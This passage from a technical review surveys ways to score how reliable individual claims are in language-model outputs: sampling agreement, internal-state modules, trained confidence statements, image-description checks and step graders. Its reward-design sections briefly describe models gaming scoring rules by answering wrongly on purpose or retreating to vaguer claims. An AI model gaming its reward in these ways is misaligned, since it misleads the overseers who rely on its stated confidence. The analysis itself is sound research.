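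Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), combines agreement between samples with questions about individual claims:

1. The model writes five long answers to the same prompt and splits them into claims.
2. It writes up to three questions about each claim, and answers each question several times without seeing the long text.
3. It estimates how many of these short answers contradict the claim or the ones before it.
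4. The final score combines this contradiction rate with the share of long answers that support the claim. Contradictions of earlier claims also count, but their weight falls with distance.

Across six models, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on LongFact. Agreement between the long answers gave 0.83 and 0.72 without any questions. A score based only on the model's uncertainty in its short answers gave 0.71 and 0.60. So the questions seem useful in addition to agreement, but not in place of it. Counting doubt about earlier claims against later ones added less than one point in a test on four of the models.

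The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. For GPT-4o alone, Fan and colleagues generated 61,161 short answers to score 9,035 claims. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method, which already uses many. IUQ also relies on the same model to split the text, write the questions and judge the contradictions, so the model's mistakes can enter at each step.

### Comparing the methods

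*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared several of these methods on the same test. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote biographies of 500 people and answers to 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claims and marked each claim right or wrong by checking it against the relevant Wikipedia article. In a sample of these marks, GPT-4o agreed with about nine in ten.

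The methods differed in the size of the unit, what they compared it with, and how they measured agreement. The table gives the best AUROC for each type of claim-level method, as a range across the five models. The last column is a rough count of the extra language model calls for an answer with 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with each full sample | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
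| Build a graph of claims and samples | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Ask the model how confident it is in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 26 |
| Write one question per claim and compare the answers | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The simplest agreement method is hard to beat. Graph-based scores came out ahead in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by as much as 0.01, and they need three times as many comparisons between claims and samples. Questions for each claim did worst on the science and geography prompts despite requiring by far the most calls, although many of those calls produce only short answers. Simply asking the model for its confidence was also weak. (Training can improve these stated confidences, as the next section explains.)

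Ten samples were more than necessary. When claims were compared with full samples, increasing the number of samples from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five added less than 0.01.

When other samples don't mention a claim, that seems to be some evidence against it, perhaps because facts a model has learned tend to recur across its samples. Suppose a biography names the hospital where its subject was born, two of ten samples name the same hospital, and the other eight don't name one. A score that measures support will be about 0.2, while a score based only on contradictions will be close to 1 because no sample disagrees. LUQ divides support by the sum of support and contradiction, so samples that don't mention the claim have little effect on its score. In the study, plain support ranked claims better than either alternative for all five models on both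 datasets. However, it will often give low scores to details that are true but minor.

The study also found a higher AUROC for claims than for sentences throughout. The best sentence-level scores reached only 0.65 to 0.72 on biographies and 0.57 to 0.67 on the other topics. But the two tasks weren't equally hard, because a single wrong detail can make a whole sentence wrong. Only 35 to 58% of the sentences were right, compared with 65 to 79% of the claims. The result also conflicts with the finding, mentioned earlier, that model confidence ranked whole lines of an output better than the atomic units inside them. Whether finer units get better or worse scores depends on the kind of text and how the score is made.

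Scores with an AUROC of nearly 0.8 can help somebody checking a biography choose which claims to check first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of all claims were right, compared with about 90% in the better-scored half. These figures imply that roughly 46% of the claims in the worse-scored half were wrong, and that this half contained about four-fifths of the errors. Checking it is substantially better than checking a random half, which would be expected to find only half of the errors, but the overseer still has to check half of the text. Most of the scores were also poorly calibrated, so they don't reliably show when to stop checking.

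The study tested older models on topics with long Wikipedia articles, so its results may not hold for newer models or obscure topics. It also left out claim scores built from token probabilities or internal states, so it can show which way of measuring agreement works best, but not whether agreement is the best signal.

### Modules that read internal states

Repeated sampling is slow because the model has to write everything several times. A faster option is to train a small module that predicts errors from the model's internal calculations while the model writes a single answer. The module needs access to those calculations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide, so researchers have worked mostly with open models.

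Uncertainty heads, which Shelmanov and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to score claims without retraining the model. They are attached to the model and use its token probabilities and attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. The heads are trained on claims already labelled right or wrong, and the model itself is not changed.

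SpanUQ, the module built by Zhang and colleagues, reads hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at every layer. In a preliminary test on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the signs of uncertainty were strongest in layers 20 to 26. SpanUQ averages the hidden states from three of these layers. It then uses 32 slots, each of which can predict where one span starts and ends. An average answer contains about 15 spans, so many slots stay empty. For each span it finds, the module pools information from the words inside and gives an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. A second pass then refines the scores.

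SpanUQ marks spans in the original text without a separate splitter. In a biography of the actor John Derek, it gave a score of 0.94 to an invented birth name and 0.03 to a correct fact about his career. Marking and scoring the spans added less than 3% to the time needed to generate an answer. Preparing the training data beforehand took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 of calls to another model, and training took a further three to nine hours. Both steps must be repeated for each new model, because a module trained on one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's.

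SpanUQ learns to predict agreement, not truth. To make the training labels, Qwen3-14B wrote a main answer and 20 further samples. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or did not mention each one. The label for a claim is

label = contradicting samples ÷ (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If twelve samples support a claim, three contradict it and five don't mention it, the label is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 across five models. This measures how well it predicted the kind of labels it was trained on, so the score would be just as high if those labels had little to do with facts.

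Zhang and colleagues therefore also recruited five people to check 2,000 randomly chosen spans from Qwen3-14B's answers. The annotators had to cite an outside source for every judgement, and they found 18.6% of the spans wrong. Only one person judged each span, so some of these judgements may be mistaken. From the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report, it is possible to work out how many of the roughly 372 errors an overseer would have found by checking the 400 spans that each method scored as most doubtful:

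| Order of checking | Errors found in 400 checks | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 204 | 55% |
| Simpler module, given the correct span boundaries | 167 | 45% |
| Average uncertainty of the span's tokens | 129 | 35% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 114 | 31% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 110 | 30% |
| Random | 74 | 20% |

About half of the 400 spans that SpanUQ rated most doubtful were wrong, so checking them would find many more errors than checking 400 spans at random. The comparison with SelfCheckGPT is less fair because Zhang and colleagues gave each response one SelfCheckGPT score and applied it to every span, so the method could not rank spans within a response. They did the same with the model's stated confidence. They did not include the simple method of comparing claims with samples, which did well in the comparative study.

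The 20-sample labels better show what SpanUQ loses by using only one answer. Of the 438 spans with a label of 0.2 or more, about 282 were wrong. A person checking those spans would have found many more errors than with SpanUQ's scores, for slightly more checks. Someone overseeing a few important reports might prefer to generate the samples, while a company that serves millions of answers would probably choose SpanUQ.

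### Errors that a model repeats

Confident errors are the main weakness of all these methods. If a model gives the same wrong date in 98 of 100 answers, that date gets an agreement score of 0.98, the same as a correct date given equally often. Taking 1,000 samples instead of 100 would estimate more precisely how often the model gives each date, but it would not show which one is correct. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong.

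The human check of SpanUQ's training labels shows how common this is. The table groups the 2,000 spans by label. A span's label is the share of samples that contradicted it, out of those that took a position on it. The error counts are calculated from the rates.

| Label | Spans | Wrong | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
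| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

The error rate rises steadily with disagreement, so the labels are informative. With a cut-off of 0.5, people judged 77.7% of the 291 high-uncertainty spans and 8.6% of the 1,709 low-uncertainty spans to be wrong. Because there are far more low-uncertainty spans, they still contain about 147 of the 373 errors, or 39%. An overseer who checked only the high-uncertainty spans would miss all of these.

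The model makes some of these 147 errors only some of the time. About 56 had a label of 0.2 or more, and a lower cut-off would flag them but lead to more wasted checks. Some of the other 91 may be invented details that most samples left out. The label ignores samples that don't mention a claim, so a claim that one sample supports and 19 leave out gets a label of 0. A score that counted omissions against a claim might have caught some of those. Therefore, probably fewer than 91 errors, or less than a quarter of the total, would stay hidden no matter how many samples were drawn.

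There were also mistakes in the other direction, as 22.3% of the high-uncertainty spans were correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these and found that the samples did disagree about the fact in 40 of them. In those 40 cases the score had measured the model's uncertainty correctly, so better splitting or judging would not remove the wasted checks.

Some repeated errors, like the biography built around the wrong profession, come from the prompt rather than from what the model learned in training. Short questions about single claims can expose these errors, which may be why IUQ improves on agreement alone. They help less when the model has learned a common misconception. Comparing answers from different models can help in that case, unless they learned the same misconception from similar data.

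Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's internal states might also reveal doubt that never appears in its text. But in SpanUQ's training, an error that every sample repeats gets a label of 0, so the module learns to treat it as certain. A module trained on whether claims are true, as uncertainty heads are, might at least learn to recognize confident errors. That training requires checking claims against outside evidence, and the module may still fail on subjects that the training claims did not cover.

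For the overseer, flagged and unflagged text differ mainly in how many checks it takes to find an error. At a cut-off of 0.5, she would have found one about every 1.3 checks of flagged spans, compared with nearly twelve checks of randomly chosen unflagged spans.

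## Training a model to state its confidence claim by claim

Claim-level confidence is easiest to get if the model can write a score beside each claim as it goes, because an overseer then needs neither repeated samples nor access to the model's internal calculations. Without training for this task, models score their claims badly, as the comparison of scoring methods showed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when frontier models scored the claims in their maths solutions, accuracy hardly depended on the stated confidence. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers had trained for the task, was right more often when it stated higher confidence.

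Such training usually has four steps:

1. The model answers a few thousand questions.
2. A splitter lists the claims in each answer, unless the model has already written them as a list.
3. A fact-checker, usually a language model with search results, labels each claim as right or wrong.
4. Training rewards the model for high confidence in true claims and low confidence in false ones.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

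Training is more likely to work if the model already has information about its errors that it doesn't report. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such information in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence in each answer, and later judged whether the answer was right. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal state at the line break after each answer.

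Stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally good at predicting whether an answer was correct, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76, but they contained different information. Stated confidence also predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which wrong answers the model would later reject, while token probabilities did no better than guessing. The probe reached at least 0.89. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects only part of a richer internal signal.

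Training could therefore improve on what models report. But the probe predicted the model's own verdict, and the model accepted 68% of its wrong answers as right, so a model that fully reported this signal could still make many confident errors. The study also covered only short answers.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

Training needs a reward that the model can't increase by exaggerating. A common choice is the Brier score, a penalty for the gap between confidence and truth:

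penalty = (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. If the model states 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 for a true claim and 0.49 for a false one, an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 0.95, the average is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.27. For a claim that is true with probability p, the average penalty is

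p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model can't change the first part by stating a different confidence, and the second part is zero only when c equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. A logarithmic penalty also has it, but the plain distance between c and z does not:

| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
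| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

When a claim is true 70% of the time and the penalty is the plain distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), the model gets its lowest average penalty by stating 100% confidence.

Developers usually want the model to be right as well as honest about its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right score higher. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could sometimes score higher by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a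 deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

### Hedges and numbers

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a model to state its confidence in individual claims within a long answer. They had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on each topic, then used another model to merge them into one, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" based on how often each claim had appeared. They trained Llama to write paragraphs like the merged ones, then trained it further with a simulated reader, which used Llama's paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Both simulated and human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the resulting model's paragraphs than from those of a model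 trained only for accuracy, and they were right at least as often.

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to hedge in plain words, without numbers. GPT-4o split the model's answers into atomic claims and checked them. It then made good examples by rewriting some false claims as statements like "I am not sure when she was born", and bad examples by hedging true claims and leaving false ones alone. The model being trained first imitated the good examples, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to train a model to favour the better one. From a hedge like the one above, an overseer can see that the birth date is missing, but has no date to check.

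A model can express its confidence as a number without removing the claim. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. *LoVeC* scores whole sentences to avoid a separate step of splitting the text into atomic claims. Methods such as *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) need that step because they score atomic claims after the text is finished. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, one LoVeC model gave 2 to the false statement that doctors treat the disease with antibiotics. It did less well on *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case about scientific testimony, where it gave 8 to a false sentence saying that a panel of court-appointed scientists evaluates the evidence, and 10 to a later sentence correctly saying that the trial judge does.

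LoVeC's results with different rewards mostly fit the table above. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.5 points with a logarithmic reward, 8.7 with a squared one and 10.8 with plain distance. The logarithmic and squared rewards are both proper, so the difference between their results probably comes from the logarithmic reward's much heavier penalty for confident errors.

LoVeC improved calibration far more than ranking. On a test set of topics from real chatbot conversations, the calibration gap for Llama 3 8B was 2.5 points with LoVeC and 21.5 with LUQ, the method based on repeated samples. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.57 for both. LoVeC also ran about 20 times faster, which is therefore its main advantage for an overseer choosing what to check first. Averaging the two methods' scores improved the ranking on biographies from 0.67 for LoVeC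 alone to 0.73, but tripled the calibration gap to 18 points.

### CURE

CURE, the training method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, teaches a model to reason about what it knows, list atomic claims with a confidence for each, and then write its answer from that list. The usual order is to write the answer first and then split it into claims. One example that shows the model this format is about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago. Police had fired on strikers the day before, and sources disagree about how many died. In the list, the claim that police killed two demonstrators has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several has 0.95. The final answer includes only the second claim.

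The main experiments train Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. **Format.** The model imitates about 3,000 examples. VeriScore checks the claims in these, and a larger model adjusts the confidences to fit: above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, then favours claims that answer the question, can be checked and match the reasoning.
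2. **Calibration.** The model writes four outputs for each of 4,000 prompts. The larger model takes the one with the worst Brier score and corrects its confidences without changing the claims. DPO then trains the model to favour the corrected version. Both versions contain the same claims, so the comparison is about confidence alone.
3. **Accuracy.** The reward is the sum of (z − 0.6) over all claims. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This reward doesn't apply to the words and numbers that express confidence, which protects the calibration from the previous stage.

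After training, CURE drops every claim with confidence below 0.8 and writes the answer from the rest, showing each claim's score. The table compares CURE with the untrained model, whose confidence comes from token probabilities, and with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance.

| Questions | Accuracy, L2RF | Accuracy, CURE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
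| FactBench (prompts that often cause errors) | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

CURE made the answers considerably more accurate, but its scores are only moderately good at finding the remaining errors. Agreement between samples reached 0.72 to 0.80 on biographies in the earlier comparison, although with different and mostly larger models. CURE also had a larger calibration gap on biographies than the untrained model, 0.19 against 0.12. *Think Through Uncertainty* attributes this to the untrained model's low accuracy, which happened to match its uniformly low confidence. That may explain the calibration figures, but not why CURE didn't improve the ranking.

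The cut-off also makes the scores less useful for checking, because it removes the most doubtful claims and leaves the reader only those scored between 0.8 and 1. An overseer with time to check would be better off with the full list, since some of the dropped claims are true and she could restore them.

The researchers also tried to train accuracy and calibration together by adding the Brier score to the accuracy reward. About 95% of the model's confidence scores then exceeded 0.9, and the AUROC on FactBench was at most 0.62. This reward barely penalizes overconfidence. If 85% of claims are true, stating 0.95 for all of them instead of a calibrated 0.85 lowers the reward by only roughly 0.01 per claim, while replacing a single false claim with a true one raises it by about 1.9. The model therefore learns mostly from which claims are true, and very little from how well its confidence fits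 them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by comparing whole outputs that contain different claims. Even when the researchers used it only to train calibration, the AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.65 for DPO.

Two other papers report further problems with reinforcement learning. A model learns only from the confidence values it tries, so one that nearly always states 0.9 has little chance to learn that 0.3 would sometimes get a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes using supervised examples to widen the range of stated values before reinforcement learning, much as CURE's first stage does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning for sentence-level confidence often produced gibberish, typically after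 a confidence tag that the model had failed to close. The paper adds a penalty for gibberish, along with rewards for correct answers and correct format.

### Fewer and vaguer claims

A scoring rule rewards honest confidence in a given claim, but a model's average penalty also depends on which claims it makes. With honest confidence, the average Brier penalty is 0.21 for a claim that is 70% likely to be true and under 0.05 for one that is 95% likely. A model can therefore lower its penalty by keeping to obvious facts, which can also raise its factual precision.

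Band and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their models on biographies. Even before reinforcement learning, their hedging model was more accurate than the one trained for accuracy, which they attribute to the hedging model making less precise claims. In their example, the accuracy-trained model's biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 designer, gives five specific years, while the calibrated model's gives none.

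Yang and colleagues counted the claims in an average answer from Mistral 7B before and after LoGU training:

| Questions | True claims | False claims | Hedges after training | Hedges on facts the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 81% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 55% |
| Topics from chatbot conversations | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 62% |

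The biographies had 21 fewer false claims but only six more hedges, so the model must have left out most of the false claims without saying so. They also lost about five true claims, which was still a good tradeoff. On LongFact, where the model was already fairly accurate, the answers lost more than six true claims and between two and three false ones.

CURE guards against this mainly by applying a penalty to every claim, true or false. With a penalty of zero, the model could pad its answers with guesses, because false claims would not lower its reward. A penalty of 1 would cancel the reward for a true claim, and in the experiments a penalty this high made the model cautious, and its answers covered fewer of the expected facts. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best balance, with coverage close to that of the untrained model. Users can also move the cut-off to get more facts or fewer errors without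 retraining.

LoVeC largely avoids the problem because its reward depends mostly on the model's stated confidence, with only a small bonus for correct content. Answers averaged 131 to 134 words after training, compared with 134 before, and their accuracy rose by only one or two points. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each trained model and found no systematic repetition or copying.

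### Hedging on known facts

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made omission easier to detect by asking for specific facts, such as a film's director and release date. They counted a fact as unknown if the model failed to give it in any of five attempts at a short question. The prompts asked the models to express uncertainty where appropriate, but none of the ten models, from 2023 and 2024, hedged on more than 6% of the unknown facts in its long answers.

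Training Llama 3 8B on long answers raised the share of unknown facts it hedged from 1% to 41%, but lowered the share of known facts it stated correctly from 82% to 58%. Overall, the model handled 51% of the facts properly both before and after training, either by stating a known fact correctly or by hedging an unknown one. The test may exaggerate the harm, because it treats a fact as known if the model gets it right even once in five attempts, and hedging can be reasonable when the model is right that rarely.

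Prompting could make models hedge much more widely. When Yang and colleagues put pairs of confident and hedged answers in the prompt, Llama hedged on 92% of the unknown facts in short questions but answered only 14% of the known ones correctly. LoGU tries to prevent this by using bad examples that hedge true claims. These examples work best when taken from the model's own answers, since different models are unsure about different facts. LoGU also limits the share of hedged claims, partly because readers found answers with 60% hedging less helpful than those with 20%.

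### New subjects and formats

It is hard to predict whether calibration will carry over to other kinds of questions. Band and colleagues trained their model only on trivia, yet it remained better calibrated than the models they compared it with on science and biomedical questions and on biographies. In UNCLE, training on long answers also helped Llama with short ones, but training on short answers raised the rate of hedging on unknown facts in long answers to only 13%.

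LoVeC's confidence scores carried over well to biographies but less well to short trivia questions, where its models had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 from comparing repeated samples. A method trained on that trivia dataset, with about 30 times as many examples, reached 0.86.

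## Scoring objects in image descriptions and steps in reasoning

The claims in an image description or a chain of reasoning depend on each other more than the claims in a biography, most of which an overseer can check one at a time. If there is no cat in a photo, the claim that the cat is grey is wrong too. If step two of a calculation is wrong, step three may give a wrong number even if its own arithmetic is correct.

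### Splitting an image description

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Suppose one describes a photo as "A grey cat sits to the left of two mugs on a wooden table." A splitter turns this into claims about objects (there is a cat), attributes (the cat is grey), numbers (there are two mugs), actions (the cat is sitting) and relations (the cat is to the left of the mugs). The splitting instructions in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) use roughly these categories. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts errors similarly and treats invented objects as the most harmful kind.

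If a description mentions a grey cat but the animal is really a dog, several claims fail at once, so it makes sense to check the object before its colour or position. *HalLoc* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and trains small models to give each token up to four separate probabilities of error, for objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. The word "grey" can therefore get a high probability of error even when "cat" gets a low one.

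Earlier measures count errors but don't score individual objects in a new description. CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), compares a description with human annotations of the image and calculates

share of false objects = mentions of objects not in the image ÷ all mentions of objects

A second version measures the share of sentences that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), tests a model with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and scores its yes or no answers. Both methods require a record of what is in the image.

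### Where an object's confidence comes from

Image descriptions can be scored with the same kinds of signal as text, and with some that use the image. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compared several of these signals on five models' descriptions of 400 images of everyday scenes. Each description was split into atomic claims. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

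The first signal was the average probability the model gave to the claim's words when it was shown the claim again with the image. The second was a score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. For the third, the researchers asked the model that had written the description whether each claim was true and used its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no". The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

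| Model | Word probability | Separate checker (CLIP) | Model's own yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Asking the model worked much better here than it did for most text claims in the earlier comparison, where the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.69. This is probably because the model can process the image again, whereas a model asked about a biography can use only what it learned in training. CLIP did little better than guessing for four of the models, but it is old, and a modern detector might do better.

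The yes-or-no scores are still far too high for false claims. Qwen3-VL gave true claims an average score of 93% and false ones 77%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues set a cut-off meant to leave few errors among the unflagged claims. On 100 further images, this cut-off flagged 79% of Qwen3-VL's false claims, but only about 12% of the flagged claims were false. An overseer would therefore check eight or nine flagged claims for each error she found. Each check might take only seconds if she can see the picture and knows what to look for, but checking a medical scan would take longer.

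A trained module can do better on objects alone. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each object word is correct, and had an AUROC of 0.935 on descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.82 in the table, because it covers only objects that annotators had listed for each image and leaves out attributes and relations.

Part of the improvement comes from two patterns. False objects tend to appear late in a description, and the model usually mentions them only once. Zohrabi and colleagues found that at most positions in the text, attention to the image is at least as high when a model names a false object as when it names a real one. These patterns had led earlier researchers to believe that attention is higher for real objects, because attention falls as a description gets longer and real objects tend to come earlier.

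They therefore use two small networks. One estimates f, the probability that the object is real, mainly from attention and token probabilities. It learns from examples balanced so that position and repetition reveal nothing. The other estimates g from position and repetition alone. The combined probability is

fg ÷ [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals are slightly against an object, with f = 0.4. If the object appears early and often, g might be 0.9, which gives a combined probability of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86. If it appears once near the end, g might be 0.6, which gives 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.5. When the researchers used the scores to remove false objects, 19.4% of sentences still contained one on the CHAIR measure, compared with 36.1% when the scores left out position and repetition. An overseer without access to the model's internals could apply the same rule by hand,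 first checking objects that appear late and only once.

Another approach is to alter the image. Suppose a model gives the word "red" a probability of 80% when it describes a kettle. If this falls to 30% when somebody blurs the kettle, the model was using the picture. If it stays at 80%, the word may have come from associations the model learned in training. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With only two outcomes, "red" and "not red", the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.53 in the first case and 0 in the second.

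In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise to the part of training images that showed the object in question, and trained models to state confidence that matched how unclear the object had become. This improved calibration on questions about objects, which are an easier format than long descriptions.

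*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) also trains models with altered images, but separates confidence in what the model saw from confidence in how it reasoned. If a model gives the wrong total for a bar chart, it may have misread a bar or added the numbers incorrectly. A single score for the answer would not show an overseer whether to check the chart or the sum.

### What a step score means

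A step can follow correctly from the steps before it and still be wrong because one of them is. Suppose a school buys six boxes of 24 pencils and 40 loose ones, gives away 34, and divides the rest among five classes. A model calculates the cost of each class's share at 20 cents a pencil:

| Step | Calculation | Valid by itself | Everything so far right | Expected chance that everything so far is right |
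|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| 2 | 144 + 40 = 194 | No | No | 90% |
| 3 | 194 − 34 = 160 | Yes | No | 86% |
| 4 | 160 ÷ 5 = 32 | Yes | No | 81% |
| 5 | 32 × $0.20 = $6.40 | Yes | No | 77% |

The right answer is $6.00. Only step 2 contains a mistake, but every later number is wrong.

The last column shows what to expect before anybody checks, if each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so nearly a quarter of such chains contain an error even though every step looks safe. That chance could rise to as much as 95% if errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the model misread the question, and it falls to 75% if no two errors ever occur in the same chain. Multiplying is exact even without independence if 95% is the chance that a step is right when all the earlier ones are.

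Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the mistake in step 2 a native error and the ones in steps 3 to 5 accumulation errors. Their method uses a language model to link each step to its premises, meaning the earlier steps it uses. It then checks each step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against those premises. Finally, it follows the links and marks any otherwise valid step that depends on a false one as an accumulation error.

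On school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the right premises, but 14% of the links it gave between steps and premises were wrong. On competition problems, it found 90% of the right premises, and 31% of its links were wrong. Checking steps against their premises made error identification 6 to 16 points more accurate. The links also help after an overseer finds a mistake, because they show which later steps need redoing.

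### Models that grade each step

A process reward model is trained to grade each step of a solution. People can label the steps for training, but collecting labels automatically is cheaper. The usual method stops a solution after some step, has a language model finish it many times, and labels the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75.

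Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, read such a score as the chance that the model will eventually reach the right answer. This differs from both kinds of correctness in the pencil example. A perfect first step on a hard problem might score 0.3 because the model will probably make a mistake later, while a wrong step might score well if the model usually corrects such mistakes. A low score is therefore a reason to expect a wrong final answer, but the error may be in another step or may not have happened yet.

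Park and colleagues found that even leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially with weaker models and unfamiliar, difficult problems. One reason is that this chance depends on which model will finish the solution, and process reward models don't have that information. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also found more overestimation on unfamiliar problems, even after removing the effect of switching models. Park and colleagues reduced the calibration error by retraining the last layer of the process reward models to predict a range, including a cautious figure that the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten.

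*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a grader can identify the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions in which people marked the errors, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Using only the first error avoids deciding how to label later steps that are valid but build on it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes one way to turn scores into an answer, which is to choose the first step where the estimated chance that everything so far is right falls below 0.5.

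The final score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything gets zero. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) collects results in which three process reward models trained on automatic labels scored between 27 and 32 out of 100. GPT-4o, with only a prompt, scored 62, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 88. Scores were lower on harder problems, and *ProcessBench* warns that some of the human labels for those problems may be wrong.

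Newer models are probably much better at this. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 of the easier ProcessBench solutions. The model found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and approved 97 of 100 correct ones. But it had reference solutions to compare them with, which an overseer with a new problem would not have.

### Confidence stated during reasoning

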